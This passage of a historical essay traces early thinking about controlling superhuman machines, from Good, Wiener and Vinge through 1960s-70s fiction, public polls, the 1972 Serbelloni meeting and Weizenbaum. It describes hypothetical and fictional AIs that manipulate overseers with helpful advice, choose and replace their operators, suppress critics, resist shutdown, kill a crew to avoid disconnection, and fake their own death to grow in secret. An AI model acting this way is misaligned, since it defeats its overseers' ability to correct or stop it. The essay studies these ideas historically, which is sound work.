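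A limit on the total gain is not necessarily reassuring either. If the first redesign added 1,000 points instead of 20, and each later gain was half the one before, the total would approach a limit of 2,100. Nobody knows what such scores would mean in practice, and even the first machine in the series is by definition far cleverer than the people who are supposed to control it.

Good had some reasons to expect large gains in machine intelligence. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people could make brains "by the usual method". Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. Good thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much as one with ordinary human intelligence would be ultraintelligent. But this was a guess about a single step, and we can't infer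 from it what would happen at later steps.

In his 1962 chapter, Good also gave reasons for doubt. He wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable or "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large. If machine intelligence had such a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses, but he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. An editor added that some problems might still be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection applies to any science in which experiments take longer than thinking.

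The economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of such improvement with Yudkowsky in 2008, and the two published their exchanges. Evidence about the value of r began to appear only when AI systems started doing AI research.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Good's proviso seems circular. People would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on its answer only if it was already docile. A machine that was not docile could also offer a plan for its own control and would have every reason to make the plan convincing.

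Good measured the "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis by comparing how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose people think the machine is equally likely to be docile or hostile. Suppose also that a docile machine would produce a sound and convincing plan nine times out of ten, and a hostile one would produce a flawed but equally convincing plan just as often. The ratio is 0.9 to 0.9, so a convincing plan is no evidence either way, and people should still think there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine is docile.

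If experts can find the flaw in 60 per cent of the hostile machine's plans, only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of its attempts get past them, and the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.36, or 2.5 to 1. When a machine's plan passes, the chance that the machine is docile rises to about 71 per cent. The reasoning is therefore not completely circular, because people can learn something from an answer if they have some way to check it that doesn't depend on the machine.

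It is often easier to check an idea than to discover it. The programmers in Good's example might not have thought of comparing the isosceles triangle with its mirror image, but they could check the proof in a moment. A control plan is much harder to check, because that requires predicting how a machine cleverer than the checkers will behave in new situations. People could start with a machine only slightly more capable than themselves, check its advice and use it to help control the next one, but a fast intelligence explosion would not leave time for this.

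The writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and illustrated the danger with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the readers do. Over several years, Vinge argued, a prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

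### Who would be holding the switch?

Good took the problem of control more seriously in 1970. By then he was a professor at Virginia Tech and had divided computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) stressed both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences could be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

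He also answered people who proposed simply switching off the machine if it tried to take over, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. The machine could begin by recommending who should operate it, and might suggest well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Next it could replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off. It could have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed machinery, and later imprisoned or executed if necessary.

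Good's argument differs from Wiener's because faster news would not help. Wiener's operator would press the switch if the news arrived in time, whereas the people at the switch of Good's machine know what is happening and do not want to press it. People first give up control by accepting sensible advice about staffing, and resistance begins only once the robots are in place.

The early steps are also hard to recognise as hostile, because a machine whose only goal was good maintenance might recommend the same well-paid, experienced operators. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison is apt, but voters can usually follow a politician's reasoning and can choose a different politician. They could do neither with the single world machine that Good wanted in 1962.

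A simple rule, such as never letting the machine choose its own operators, would block Good's story at the start. It would not block every other way the machine could escape control, and people might abandon the rule if the machine's advice on everything else had been excellent. Good also did not explain why the machine would try to stay on, though Samuel's idea of subsidiary aims could supply a reason.

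In the same paper Good considered what would happen if the machines won. If people died out and machines could not be conscious, he wrote, there would be only "a zombie world", complex and interesting but with nobody to be interested in it. He gave this world a utility of zero, which he thought was better than the negative utility of many human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery.

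Good's ranking follows from his assumptions, but it compares the zombie world, with its utility of zero, to some of the worst human societies. Anyone who expects humanity's future to have positive utility should count its replacement by the zombie world as a loss. The ranking also depends on the machines being unconscious. In 1965 Good had asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. If machines can suffer, a world without people could have negative utility too.

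In 1982 Good wrote that the philosophical problems of ethics were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years. He suggested that one possible approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. Designers would not have to write down the right values in advance, a task Wiener had thought dangerous to get wrong. But this approach relies on the machine in the same way as Good's 1965 proviso, with the added difficulty that people have no agreed way to check an answer in ethics.

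A machine could also know the right answer and not act on it. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Its designers would still have to choose its goals, just as better guidance makes Good's missile more accurate without changing its target.

### Competition between nations

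Cade, like Good, expected a single machine to rule the world. He thought rivalry would push governments into surrendering their decisions to machines. In a 1966 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints, he wrote that building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, and that if the West held back, countries "more accustomed to iron dictatorships" would go ahead.

Cade expected the use of such "mechanical ministers" to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth. Good had imagined the American and Russian machines merging peacefully under the United Nations, but Cade thought rivalry between nations would produce a single authority. Cade's version requires less goodwill, but he assumed that the nation with the best machine would quickly dominate the rest. If several nations had machines of similar quality, they might prevent one another from dominating for a while, although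 each would still have given up control of its own policy to its machine.

In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the first ultraintelligent machine, but changed "depends" to "may depend". He immediately added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. He thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of such a machine, but found the temptation to speculate irresistible. If Lukasiewicz was right, Good had no basis for confidence about what the machine would do for human survival. Good himself had asked, a few lines after his claim about survival, who he was to guess what principles the later machines would use.

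Good later doubted his opening sentence as well. In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it, Good noted that he had written the sentence during the Cold War and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that he thought "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

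Barrat, whose own book argues that the intelligence explosion will end badly, calls this a U-turn. It certainly reverses the opening sentence, but Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and the uncertain sign in 1965. The reason he gave in 1998 was much the same as Cade's and had nothing to do with any discovery about machines. The note is playful and very short, and Good said only that he suspected the change was needed, so it is hard to tell how firmly he believed it.

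## What did magazines, novels and films tell the public?

Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared in a technical yearbook, and Wiener's lecture in a journal for scientists. The general public was more likely to come across the idea of a runaway machine in a magazine, a paperback or a film.

On 24 February 1964, less than a month before Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report printed its interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. The magazine asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand. Wiener said that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people were so dazzled by machines that they had stopped asking which jobs to keep for themselves. If machines became smarter than people for that reason, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination.

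He guessed that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases. He thought that in many of the others they were trying "to buy intelligence that isn't there". He gave no basis for the figure, and when the interviewer asked for examples of unintelligent automation, he said it was not his field.

Wiener's warning in the interview is milder than the one he gave in 1960. In the lecture, even a diligent operator could lose control, because the machine might finish before anyone understood what it was doing. A reader of the interview could reasonably conclude that staying alert would be enough. Wiener still used his war-game example, warning that a computer with the wrong definition of victory could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He wanted systems that would show people what happens if they push the nuclear button in various circumstances, and especially when not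 to push it. People would still make the decision, but they would depend on the machine's forecast.

In Fortune that October, Burck described three public fears about computers: that they might cause mass unemployment, become so intelligent that people felt inferior, or tempt people to stop making important decisions. He dismissed the first and took the third most seriously. One of his examples, from Johnson and Kobler, was a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical measurements and ignores how ugly the result will be. The goal is incomplete, as it was in Wiener's bottle factory, but speed is not the problem here, since the planners have months to look at the map. They may not bother because the answer looks finished.

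Burck still called the warnings one-sided, since they came from "supposition and extrapolation" and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He also argued that programming a computer forces people to state their problems more thoroughly. This is a fair point about the highway, because a programmer who has to list everything that counts may notice that nobody has mentioned the view. Finally, he argued that the warnings themselves showed that people were unlikely to overlook the danger. But Butler had published his warning a century earlier, and according to Wiener, people had laughed it off.

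### The robot in Life magazine

The journalist Brad Darrach went much further in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), published in Life on 20 November 1970. The article was about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, whose builders spelled its name Shakey. The robot understood about 100 words of written English. When a scientist typed an instruction to push a block off a platform, the robot searched several rooms and found the platform but could not climb it. It then pushed a ramp against the platform, straightened it, rolled up and pushed the block off. Darrach got gooseflesh when he decided that the robot was thinking what he was thinking.

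Darrach then quoted MIT's Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would educate itself and reach genius level within months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". This is Good's intelligence explosion in terms that millions of readers could follow. Other researchers told Darrach that the timetable was somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

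Minsky later insisted that Life had misquoted him. His other forecasts from the period support his claim, at least on the dates. In 1964, Burck reported that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years. In 1967, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Minsky said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Both forecasts point to the 1990s, whereas the one in Life was for 1978 at the latest. The Life article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as Ronald. But Minsky might have changed his mind by 1970, and even if Life misquoted the date, he may still have said the rest.

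The article's most famous line, also attributed to Minsky, is that if people are lucky the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage reports that he said in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". He may well have made a joke like this, but the two versions differ on whether the machines might keep people as pets.

Darrach gave general readers a fuller argument about control than Wiener's interview or Fortune had. He wrote that society already depended on computers, and that if somebody disconnected them, the telephone system, the power grids, the airlines and the distribution of food would be in immediate trouble. Researchers expected economic planners, the military and diplomats to hand more and more of their decisions to computers. People could program a computer to test each important decision for its value to them, but a computer able to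 write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test. Darrach noted that it could do this without malice. Computers would also design better computers, which might become too complex for anyone to monitor.

Minsky was quoted as saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be like "cutting off its food supply". He reportedly added that the Russians were only about three years behind, and that America would be at their mercy if it switched its system off.

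Unlike the operators in Wiener's and Good's arguments, everyone here may see the danger and want to act, but switching the machine off would do too much damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control of its computer would do a country 100 units of damage and unplugging it would do 20. Leaders who compare the expected damage will leave the machine on as long as the chance of losing control is below 20 per cent. If the country hands over more of its work, so that unplugging would do 60 units of damage, the same leaders will accept any risk up to 60 per cent, even if the machine is no more trustworthy than before.

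According to Darrach, Minsky and Papert concluded that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything society needs to survive. A country could also maintain a slower manual system so that switching off the computers would be less disruptive, though it would have to pay for a system it hardly used.

Sceptics got little space. Darrach mentioned that many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", but he attributed this view mostly to engineers preoccupied with hardware. He did not give their reasons or include anything like Samuel's reply to Wiener. Ballatore and Natale, two scholars of popular ideas about AI, list the belief that computer scientists are Promethean heroes among the elements of the "thinking machine" myth. Darrach described Minsky and others like him in almost those words, calling them "even heroic"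 and saying they had set out on "a Promethean adventure".

### Computer stories before 1963

Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed nearly thirty science fiction stories and novels about computers for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), she concluded that machines turning on their makers had been an early theme but was no longer a major one. Most recent writers insisted that people, not computers, were responsible for decisions and new ideas. In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have relied on computers for so long that a man who can multiply with pencil and paper astonishes the government.

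Ascher cautioned that this finding came only from stories about computers, and that a writer who wanted to depict a rebellion would probably choose a robot, because it can move about.

Some stories were about machines that obeyed orders literally. In one, a programmer leaves out a seemingly minor detail and throws a whole railroad into confusion. In "Dumb Waiter" (1952), the machinery that runs a city's routine tasks obstructs people trying to return three years after a wartime evacuation. In George R. Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), an inventor instead gives his machines the desire to reach goals and the ability to change them. He realises that the next series will need benevolence as well only after the machines have invented hideous weapons and are about to destroy one another.

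Ascher drew an argument about human supervision from the stories that Wiener might have used himself. Defenders of computers said that the machine only gathers and analyses information, and a person makes the decision. She replied that the person's decision is often just "a last obvious step", because the choice of questions and relevant facts has largely settled the matter by the time an official approves, for example, a highway route.

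Such stories had a limited readership. Ascher thought the most widely read was probably a 1961 story in The Saturday Evening Post about a woman who tries to return $86.16 that the tax authorities have refunded by mistake. The official in charge turns out to be a computer, which tells her that it does not make mistakes. Ascher called this an "unfortunate portrayal".

The same year, a local newspaper raised the fear of machines taking over the world but reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Wiener was arguing against this claim at the time.

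### How fictional machines got away

The best-known stories each describe a particular way of losing control, and in several of them a safeguard fails or makes matters worse. In Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, the inventor of the overprotective robots has seen his discoveries destroy his own planet in a war. Fearing further misuse, he builds the robots so that no human being can tamper with them. This safeguard also prevents him from correcting them when he sees the harm they do. When he tries to destroy the central machine that runs them, they operate on his brain, as they have on other people's.

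Asimov wrote about robots governed by three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the other two. Ascher cites an anthologist's view that these laws did much to establish the fictional robot as a servant that does not rebel. But many of Asimov's plots depend on robots that follow the laws and still go wrong.

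In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool, and they will die without it. They give the order casually, so it has little force. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the pool. It ends up walking in circles. To use invented numbers, suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 6, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 60 divided by the distance in metres. At 20 metres the push is 3, so the robot advances. At 5 metres the push is 12, so it retreats. At 10 metres the two are equal, so it circles at that distance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger where the robot can see him, which triggers the First Law.

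The robot has not malfunctioned. Its designers had considered each law and adjustment separately and had not foreseen how they would combine. Asimov described a different kind of failure in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* cites alongside Williamson's story. Four great computers manage the world's economy and take the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. They reason that humanity would suffer if anyone removed them, so they quietly arrange small economic setbacks for people who oppose them. Protecting themselves is a subsidiary aim of the kind Samuel described, derived from an instruction to be harmless. The characters discover what the computers are doing and decide to let it continue.

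In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government deliberately gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain, so that neither an enemy nor a panicking official can interfere. The computer discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too, and the two demand a link. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the governments cut the link, and the machines launch missiles until it is restored. The machines then merge and take over the world. Colossus announces that it was built to prevent war and intends to do so.

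In Jones's story, the merger that Good had hoped for in 1962 is a catastrophe. Jones also gave a reason why governments might deliberately remove an off switch, which Wiener had not discussed. A saboteur might reach any switch that the right people can reach, and in a nuclear crisis, preventing sabotage may seem more urgent than keeping the switch available.

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) reached a far larger audience. Good and Minsky both advised Kubrick on computers, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits them with a future breakthrough in growing artificial brains. The spaceship's computer, HAL, reports a fault in an antenna part that turns out to be working properly. The astronauts go somewhere HAL cannot hear them and discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL kills four of the crew before the last one gets back inside the ship and disconnects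 it.

The film only hints at why HAL turns on the crew, by showing that HAL alone among the waking crew knows the true purpose of the mission. Clarke's novel explains that the computer was built to give accurate information and then ordered to keep a secret from the people it worked with. Neither instruction is dangerous alone, but they conflict, and the threat of disconnection gives HAL a reason to act against the crew, since it cannot complete the mission if it is switched off. A viewer who has not read the book can easily conclude that HAL simply went mad or turned evil.

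The machine in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is a program that learns to break into other computers and copies itself onto them. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, it later works out how to improve its own intelligence, starts protecting itself and acquiring resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Switching off one computer would not stop a program spread over many. The faked death is a problem for Good's advice to watch a machine's motivation, because the people watching this one would have thought the danger was over.

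### What people told the pollsters

The public had heard of "electronic brains" before most of these stories appeared. In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, an early electronic computer weighing 30 tons. It added 5,000 numbers in a second and took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Papers called the machine a "magic brain", a "robot brain" and a "mechanical Einstein". Its co-inventor John Mauchly told reporters that it did not replace original thought, and the physicist Douglas Hartree complained to the London Times about the word "brain", to little effect.

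Martin, who had written about the same material in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), argued that such headlines shaped opinion for decades. Her evidence is that people in later surveys held the same images of computers. In 1963 Robert Lee asked Americans whether they agreed with statements such as that computers can think as a human being does, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that electronic brains are "strange and frightening". Lee distinguished between seeing the computer as a useful tool and seeing it as an awesome thinking machine. Martin reports that a "significant number" of people held the second view then and in surveys of 1971, 1981 and 1991, but she gives no percentages.

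The match between headlines and answers does not show which caused which. By 1963 people had also spent years watching films and television and reading science fiction, and the headline writers may have been repeating ideas from *R.U.R.* and its successors.

*The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a Canadian government survey by the Social Survey Research Centre, provides better figures. It is based on interviews with 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. Only 13 per cent reported any direct contact with a computer, though 72 per cent had received something at home that a computer had printed, usually a bill.

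| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Computers make you feel that people are just becoming numbers | 62% |
| Computers will make people think less | 55% |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53% |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% |
| Computers will take over personal lives | 28% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% |

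The last two rows bear on Samuel's reply to Wiener. Samuel thought people feared machines because they believed machines had something like a mind. But twice as many respondents expected computers to take over their lives as thought computers could think like people, so at least half of those who expected a takeover did not hold the belief that Samuel attacked. It is less clear what they meant by "take over", since someone who dreaded a life full of computerised bills and someone who had just seen *Colossus* could both have said yes.

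Other polls found people fairly cheerful about computers. Between February and July 1975 the magazine Creative Computing questioned 843 people in the United States and Germany. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that about 85 per cent thought computers would improve education, and most did not feel particularly threatened. A third of the respondents had training or experience in computing, however, so they were not typical of either country. Even so, 92 per cent of the adults agreed that nobody can escape the influence of computers, and more than a third of all respondents thought computers dehumanise society to some extent. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1980, describes a national Louis Harris poll in which 60 per cent of Americans said computers had improved life and slightly more than half saw a threat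 to privacy.

People could already see problems with privacy, jobs and being treated as a number. A Penn State account of the historian Charles Yood's research describes a publicity campaign by the business-machine industry, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that the electronic brain would not destroy jobs. None of the questions reported from these polls was about whether anyone could switch a computer off in time, or what would happen if it carried out an order too literally.

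### Science fiction as a reason not to worry

Novelists popularised other people's warnings, but sometimes they gave the warning first. Williamson published his story thirteen years before *Science* printed Wiener's lecture. Jones and Cade, writing in the same year, both described computers taking over through superpower rivalry. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which aims to record where each significant idea first appeared, cites Ryan's novel for the idea of a machine that hides its growing powers until it is ready to act.

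A story has to follow one course of events, though, and cannot show how likely those events are. It also needs a character for the audience to fear. People who saw *2001* remember HAL's calm voice better than its conflicting orders, and a computer with a personality was the easiest kind for Samuel to dismiss.

Journalists judged whether ideas about thinking machines were serious by comparing them with science fiction. U.S. News & World Report introduced *Machines Smarter Than Men?* by asking whether the idea was "just science fiction". Wiener declined to describe the computers of the future because it "would sound too much like science fiction". Burck opened his article with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice as examples of an age-old fear, then turned to the evidence. When Darrach first heard Minsky's forecast, he wondered whether he had fallen for "a clever piece of science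 fiction", and took it seriously only after checking with other researchers.

Fiction probably helped readers who followed the plots closely understand how a safeguard fails, while giving those who knew only the outline a reason to ignore anyone who raised the subject. No pollster seems to have asked people what they had read or watched, so we can only guess which effect was larger. In 1962, Ascher hoped that computer specialists would treat science fiction writers as useful gadflies. She also wanted the specialists to explain their machines better, because the public was getting its facts and its fiction from the same places.

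## What did AI researchers of the 1970s do about the worry?

In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of whom worked on computers or AI, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. Two years earlier, Good had called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The men named loss of control as a risk and suggested ways to guard against it, but the conclusion they signed called for no action. Historians had almost entirely overlooked the meeting until Powell (2023) reconstructed it from archives in New York and London in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*.

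### Michie's meeting

Donald Michie, the organiser, had broken codes at Bletchley Park, where Good was his best friend. He then became a geneticist, and by 1972 was directing machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. He began writing to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970, and arranging the money and the villa took almost two years of letters.

In April 1971 Michie wanted to discuss the "social responsibility" of the researcher, and his outline listed only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By June 1972 the title referred to "social implications" instead, and the participants were to consider good applications as well as bad ones. The new title was also vaguer about blame, because it no longer mentioned anyone's responsibility.

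Michie had written little on the subject himself, so he sent the foundation a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory to show what he had in mind. Gregory was a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and then moved to Bristol. He argued that an invention's most important effects can start where nobody is looking. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people fell ill there. He also considered whether a machine should serve as a judge. He thought this was a moral question that measuring outcomes could not settle, so it might be wrong to let a machine pass sentence even if it made fewer mistakes than a human judge. Gregory wanted machine intelligence to be substantially different from human intelligence, to spare society the worst effects.

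Gregory did not go to Italy, and the discussion there was narrower than his paper. Michie's reading list included Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that did not discuss society, and a new article by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It did not include Wiener's 1960 lecture. The guests came from universities and from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The one outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, who attended as "lay assessor".

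Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member too. But the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the participants' wives, and the written outline of the meeting leaves her out. Olson thought the group "badly needed" anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

John McCarthy, who had helped found the field of AI in the 1950s, was there as an expert speaker. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who had reviewed the subject in *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1977), later wrote that McCarthy refused to join because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell found that this was wrong. McCarthy had told Michie in April that the participants might just waste each other's time, which may be how the story started. Powell makes a smaller mistake in placing McCarthy at MIT, which he had left for Stanford ten years earlier.

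### What the group feared

Cordell Green, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote up the discussion. His outline, which he never published, contains these risks:

- people lose freedom as they transfer decisions to machines;
- people lose control because they cannot understand complex systems;
- automatic networks that run cities disregard human values;
- political megalomaniacs use machine intelligence as an aid;
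- democracies become tyrannical through better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people;
- nations compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

Only the second and third involve a machine that does something its owners don't want. In the others, people get what they asked for, but someone still suffers.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in Nature, Michie (1973) explained how a city might lose control of its computer systems. Engineers would first use ordinary methods to build separate computer networks for functions such as traffic and banking, and then connect them. Later they would add the ability to plan and make decisions, borrowed from robots that other engineers had built to explore space and the oceans. City dwellers could end up depending on systems that nobody could fully understand or control, even though nobody had decided to hand over the city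 to them.

Michie named ten such functions, from telephones and sewage to schools and hospitals. Ten networks can interact in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 groups of two or more. An inspector who understood each of the ten programs separately could still miss a failure that happens only when, for example, the traffic, police and hospital networks respond to one another. Asimov's fictional robot, sent to fetch selenium, had only three rules and still went wrong because of how they interacted.

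Michie listed the group's remedies for this: auditing procedures for computer programs, research on "program-understanding programs" and on systems that understand whole systems, and programs to teach the users. A program-understanding program would presumably read another program and report what it does in terms people can follow. Someone would still have to decide whether to believe the report, but the explaining program could be much simpler than the one it describes, and people could test its reports against what the other program does.

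To guard against megalomaniacs, Green's outline suggests that the state monitor and control access to large databases, and that it identify "critical links in society" where monitoring would be useful. This is in tension with the fear of democratic tyranny, because a government that monitors those links gains some of the means of detection and coercion that worried the group.

The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers and form "mixed societies". It expected many benefits from machine intelligence, including aids for artists and writers and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. Michie gave more everyday examples, suggesting that hobbyists might one day build their own houses and publish their own writing.

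At the end, the participants signed a conclusion for the Rockefeller Foundation. They agreed that developments in computing had increasingly important social consequences, but said it would take more time to develop machine intelligence "to any significant degree". They did not commit to continuing the work.

### What the experts expected

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when machines would have intelligence close to an adult human's, and when the research would have a significant industrial spin-off, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over" by intelligent machines.

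In the same year, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered these questions, and Michie published the results in his Nature article. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their estimates of when machines would reach human-level intelligence were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Most respondents thought success would improve human culture. Of those who answered the question about a takeover, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

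Roughly half of the experts who answered thought there was a real risk that machines would take over. Samuel had treated this fear as a misunderstanding by people who did not know how computers worked, but these respondents knew how they worked. Michie did not say how many skipped the question, so the number who saw a serious risk is uncertain. If all 67 answered, it was about 33, but if only 40 did, it was about 20, which is less than a third of the whole group. The word "ultimate" also sets no date, and some respondents may have pictured a revolt while others pictured officials who could no longer manage without their computers.

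The forecasts were fairly sober. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of these predictions still lay in the future in 2015, despite early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Respondents who said 50 years were predicting 2022, which now looks somewhat early but hardly absurd.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed 21 possible products and asked 41 AI experts about them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then change their own. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in total.

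The experts expected prototypes of most of these machines within about a decade. They expected factory robots that could coordinate hand and eye by 1980, along with a game-playing machine that anyone could teach a new game as they would teach a person. They expected a typewriter that took dictation as accurately as a human typist by the mid-1980s, but that took decades longer. The organisers had asked the experts to rate their own expertise, and noticed that true experts tended to be modest while novices inflated their ratings. As a result, the answers of the people who knew most did not get the extra weight they deserved.

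When the same four researchers described the study in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine, they worried that fewer people would make decisions and that people would depend completely on machines for things like economic forecasts. They also worried about existing robots, some of which were fast and strong enough to hurt people. They thought any device combining "mobility, speed, strength, and unpredictability" could be extremely hazardous, especially around children.

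They asked whether a designer should be free to release such a machine into streets and homes without review. They suggested a board like the safety and ethics boards in medicine, with members from AI research, law and politics. It could set standards, publish safety guidelines and recommend legislation. Nobody in Powell's account of Serbelloni proposed anything as definite, perhaps because it is harder to decide who should inspect a machine that may not exist for fifty years than who should inspect a factory robot.

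The subject had some official recognition by 1973, when the international AI conference devoted three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973).

### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum thought that some machines had already escaped human understanding. He was best known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that could imitate a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. *Science* printed his article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) a month before the Serbelloni meeting. He began it by making fun of the typical essay on the subject, which lists the benefits of computers, then the dangers, then some clever technology that will remove them. Such an essay ends by asking for more money for computer research, on the grounds that only computer scientists can protect the world from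 computers. Michie had given the article to the participants at the meeting, but Green's outline of their discussion still follows this pattern fairly closely, except that it doesn't ask for money.

Weizenbaum was worried about complicated programs with no theory behind them, which he called "enormous patchworks" of techniques that somebody had strung together until they worked. His examples were the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. He did not object to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that identified chemical compounds better than many chemists with doctorates, because it used established chemical theory. A chemist who doubted one of its answers could dispute the theory behind it.

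Weizenbaum described how people lose control of such a program. A large team writes it over many years, and most of the team has left by the time it comes into use. No person or small group then understands it, so the organisation makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. Nobody can safely change the rules either, because any substantial alteration will probably stop the whole system from working. By then too many people depend on the system for the organisation to get rid of it. Weizenbaum said that this had already happened to the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked or could replace.

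Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine only after it has finished its task, and called the 1960 article "remarkably prescient". Wiener's machine gets ahead of people because it is fast and can learn, but Weizenbaum's argument also applies to a slow machine that learns nothing, so long as it outlasts the people who knew how it worked.

Weizenbaum also thought that responsibility disappeared in the Pentagon's computer systems, which, he wrote, had "in a very real sense no authors". When his father settled arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He could not do that with a system that had no author. Wiener's gadget worshipers hide behind a machine to escape blame, but the officials Weizenbaum described may honestly not know whose judgement they are following.

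His evidence was thin in places. He did not examine any military program in detail. His most specific example, a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, shows that mistakes can do a lot of damage, but it does not show that nobody understood the program. The operating systems were a better example, because many of his readers had to use them. Work on the problem continued at MIT, where Rosenberg's master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), argued that the harder a system is to understand, the more people are forced to trust it.

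Weizenbaum asked computer scientists to make modest claims, to be very clear about the limits of their systems, and to refuse some work. He rejected the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" as thoroughly immoral. Cade had expected governments to reason the same way about superhuman machines. One researcher's refusal would not stop a race between governments, but Weizenbaum claimed only that the outcome depended partly on the individual.

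### Things a computer should not do

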